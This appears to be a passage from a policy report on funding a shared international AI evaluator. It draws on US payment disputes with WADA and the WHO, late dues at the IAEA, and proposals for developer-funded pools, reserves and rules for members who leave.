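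If the body had the same £66 million budget as the British institute, and contributions were based on income alone, A would owe £33 million a year. If A were the US, that would be about four times what Mint reports the US spends on its own agency. This is another reason for a cap.

### The US and the World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on drugs in sport and checks that countries and sports bodies apply them. The US did not pay its 2024 dues by the 31 December deadline. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the US owed $3.625 million, about 6% of WADA's $57.5 million budget for 2025.

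KSL's *Squabble grows as US government holds back 2024 funding* describes long-standing American dissatisfaction with how WADA handled Russian doping, and a 2020 US government study that concluded Americans weren't getting their money's worth. Congress then let the White House drug policy office withhold payments. The dispute grew after it emerged that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive in 2021 and that WADA had accepted China's explanation of contaminated food. The US wanted an independent audit of WADA's operations. WADA pointed to an investigator's July 2024 finding that it had not mishandled the case, but it had chosen the investigator itself, which was unlikely to reassure its critics.

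The American member, Rahul Gupta, automatically lost his seat on WADA's Executive Committee under its rules (RNZ (2025)). The US did not pay after this penalty, and it withheld its dues again in 2025, under a new president from the other party. In February 2026 it passed a law that set aside $3.7 million but withheld it until outside experts had audited WADA, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*. The White House drug office said the US would not be "bullied or manipulated" into paying before the audit (WTOP's *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand* (2026)).

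WADA replied that contributions can't be conditional and that independent auditors already check its accounts every year. This did not quite answer the demand, since the law concerned whether WADA's governing bodies were doing their duty, which a financial audit doesn't establish. But if WADA had accepted the demand, any other government could have set its own conditions.

WADA told AFP that it remained financially strong, partly because of extra contributions from others (eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*). The amount the United States owed later reached $11.4 million, and WADA's director general said that unstable funding directly affected its work (The Sports Examiner's *World Anti-Doping Agency Executive Board to continue discussions on government non-payment*). A body can survive losing 6% of its income and still have to postpone projects, so both statements could be true.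 An AI evaluator with a standing audit office answerable to all its members could offer a review of its conduct without letting one payer set the terms.

### The US withdrawal from the World Health Organization

The WHO lost far more when President Trump ordered the US to leave on 20 January 2025 and told officials to pause future payments. In the order, *Withdrawing the United States From the World Health Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), he blamed the WHO for mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from its members. He also complained of "unfairly onerous payments", noting that China has three times as many people but contributes nearly 90% less.

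That comparison must include voluntary gifts, because China's assessed share was about 15% and America's 22%. HHS's *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts recent American dues at about $111 million a year and voluntary contributions at about $570 million, so more than four fifths of the American money was voluntary. The dues may still have been unfair, but capping them would have addressed only a small part of the imbalance.

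WHO (2026) rejected the criticism, saying it had asked China for more information as soon as it heard of the first cases and had quickly shared what it knew. It accepted that no organisation had got everything right in the pandemic, but denied that nations hostile to the US were driving its agenda.

The WHO had proposed to spend $5.3 billion in 2026–27, but its members approved $4.2 billion, according to a speech by its director-general (WHO (2026)). The American exit and aid cuts by other governments both contributed to the reduction. The director-general said the organisation would have had to dismiss about 3,000 people if it had not prepared. It dismissed 1,241, because 1,162 people retired or left voluntarily and higher assessed contributions saved about 600 posts.

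The WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise assessed contributions from 14% of its core budget to 50% in five steps, and had approved two of them by the time of the speech. The director-general wanted to defend this policy, but the 600 posts are still decent evidence that reliable income protects staff. Earmarks made the shortage worse. By January 2026, the WHO had raised 85% of its core budget, but emergency preparedness was among the areas still short of money because donors had restricted most of their gifts to other purposes.

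The US considers that it left the WHO on 22 January 2026, but the WHO's position is that the US remains a member until it pays its dues. When the US joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave with one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current year. It gave notice, but the State Department refused to pay before leaving, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* puts the unpaid dues at $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, though other reports put the total nearer $280 million.

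### Late payments at the IAEA

A body can run short of money even when no member withdraws. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general warned of a "serious liquidity situation" because members were paying late (EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025)). A later EU statement put unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*). All EU member states had paid.

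Grossi had given a similar warning earlier, when members owed more than €200 million. Nuclear Engineering International reported him as saying that the agency would run out of money within a month and that he would be unable to pay salaries. He said 44% of members, including the major donors, were behind on their payments.

*Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, from APLN, an Asia-Pacific nuclear policy network, blames the two largest payers and calls their delays "bullying behaviour". But late payment doesn't prove that a government wants to influence inspections. For decades the US has paid many of its international dues late in the calendar year because it takes the money from a budget that begins in October. Whatever the reason for a delay, the agency still has to pay its inspectors while it waits.

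The IAEA also depends on voluntary contributions for much of its work on protecting nuclear material from theft and helping poorer members use nuclear technology. Members also made voluntary contributions to pay for some of the extra inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An AI evaluator should fund its most important tests from its assessed budget, because if it relied on voluntary contributions, it could lose those tests when a donor's priorities changed, even if every member paid its dues.

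### Money from developers

Developers could pay instead of governments, or alongside them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies paying $15 million each would raise $90 million, roughly the British institute's annual budget.

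An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. An evaluator paid equally by four clients loses a quarter of its income if a harsh report drives one away. If the fund paid the evaluator instead, a harsh report would not directly reduce its income.

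An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this reasoning. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories polluted less. The effect of the pool alone is hard to judge because several rules changed together. The results also may not carry over to AI evaluation, because measuring smoke is much easier than testing an AI model.

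A pooled fund removes evaluators' fear of losing one client but leaves other conflicts of interest. All the companies may prefer lenient tests, and they could press the fund to exclude strict evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should convene the founders and provide the first money, which would give the companies influence over the rules from the start. Evaluators may also hope for jobs at the companies, which still control access to their models.

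Voluntary contributions from companies would again give the largest payer leverage over the body. A company that supplied 40% of the fund could threaten to leave after a bad report, much as A could in the five-member example. Governments could prevent this by making the payments compulsory, collecting them themselves and passing them on under a fixed formula. To collect them, however, they would need either the cooperation of the developers' home governments or enough control over their own markets.

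Gifts in kind raise the same concern. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from the AI Security Institute and will use AI to detect biological threats. If an evaluator accepted a similar gift, it would rely on the companies it tests for its everyday tools as well as for access.

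### Preparing for arrears and exits

Reserves help most with late payments. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve to one twelfth of the regular budget, a proposal the EU supports (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*). In the five-member example, a reserve of that size would be about 8.3, enough to cover A's missing dues for two months if members paid by income, or five months if they paid equally. A reserve can run out, as the Pan American Health Organization's did in 2024 (PAHO, 2024).

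The rules on surpluses also have to allow for late payment, so an evaluator should return only money it has received. The UN must credit the unspent part of its budget to its members even when it underspent only because their dues hadn't arrived (United Nations). Under such a rule, an evaluator that budgeted 100 but received and spent only 80 would have to take 20 off the next year's bills, so it could again collect only 80 for a budget of 100.

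Multi-year commitments let an evaluator offer permanent jobs, but most governments need their parliaments to approve spending each year. DSIT calls even the British institute's four-year allocation "a guide". It would be safer for each member to pay a year in advance as a deposit. If a member then left without paying its last bill, the evaluator would still have a year's money from it while it found other funds or shrank gradually. New members would have to pay for two years at once, so poorer ones could build up the deposit over several years.

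A notice period without a deposit gives the evaluator time to prepare, but the departing member may stop paying before the period ends. The US gave the WHO the required year's notice and stopped paying when that year began, though the WHO could still use the year to plan its cuts. Even if the US had paid its dues in full, the notice rule would not have covered its voluntary contributions. A shared evaluator should therefore require notice before a member ends a large voluntary contribution, as well as before it leaves.

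Suspending votes works on governments that want to stay. Iran paid enough of its debt to keep its WHO vote in May 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. The same meeting agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the US still hadn't paid, which is a weak threat to a government that says it has already left. The IAEA suspends votes only once a member owes about two years' dues, so a large contributor can be many months behind and still vote. A shared evaluator could suspend votes after six months, with an exception for countries that can't pay. This would encourage prompt payment but wouldn't replace the money lost when a member leaves.

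Exit fees and bans on leaving mostly make governments less willing to join. A government determined to leave can refuse to pay the fee, and the other members have no easy way to collect it. The WHO's constitution has no general right of withdrawal, but seven Soviet-bloc countries still tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. The WHO treated them as inactive members and later let them return for a fraction of their unpaid dues. Such leniency makes it easier to return, but it also lowers the penalty for leaving. Some governments would already rather benefit from an AI evaluator without joining it, so making it easy to return is probably more useful than punishing departures harshly.

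A member that withdraws will know some of the evaluator's secret tests, and developers in that country could use them to train their next models. Rules on data can limit this damage, which money can't repair. The treaty should bind former members to secrecy and let the evaluator keep and use its past results. The evaluator should also close the former member's accounts and replace any tests that member has seen. It should still send that government urgent warnings, as it would any non-member.

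Staff and access to models are harder to protect than funding. When the US left the WHO, it recalled the employees and contractors it had placed there, and an AI evaluator that relied on testers on loan from member governments could lose them just as quickly. If the leading developers were based in the departing country, the evaluator might also lose access to their new models, which a financial reserve could not restore.
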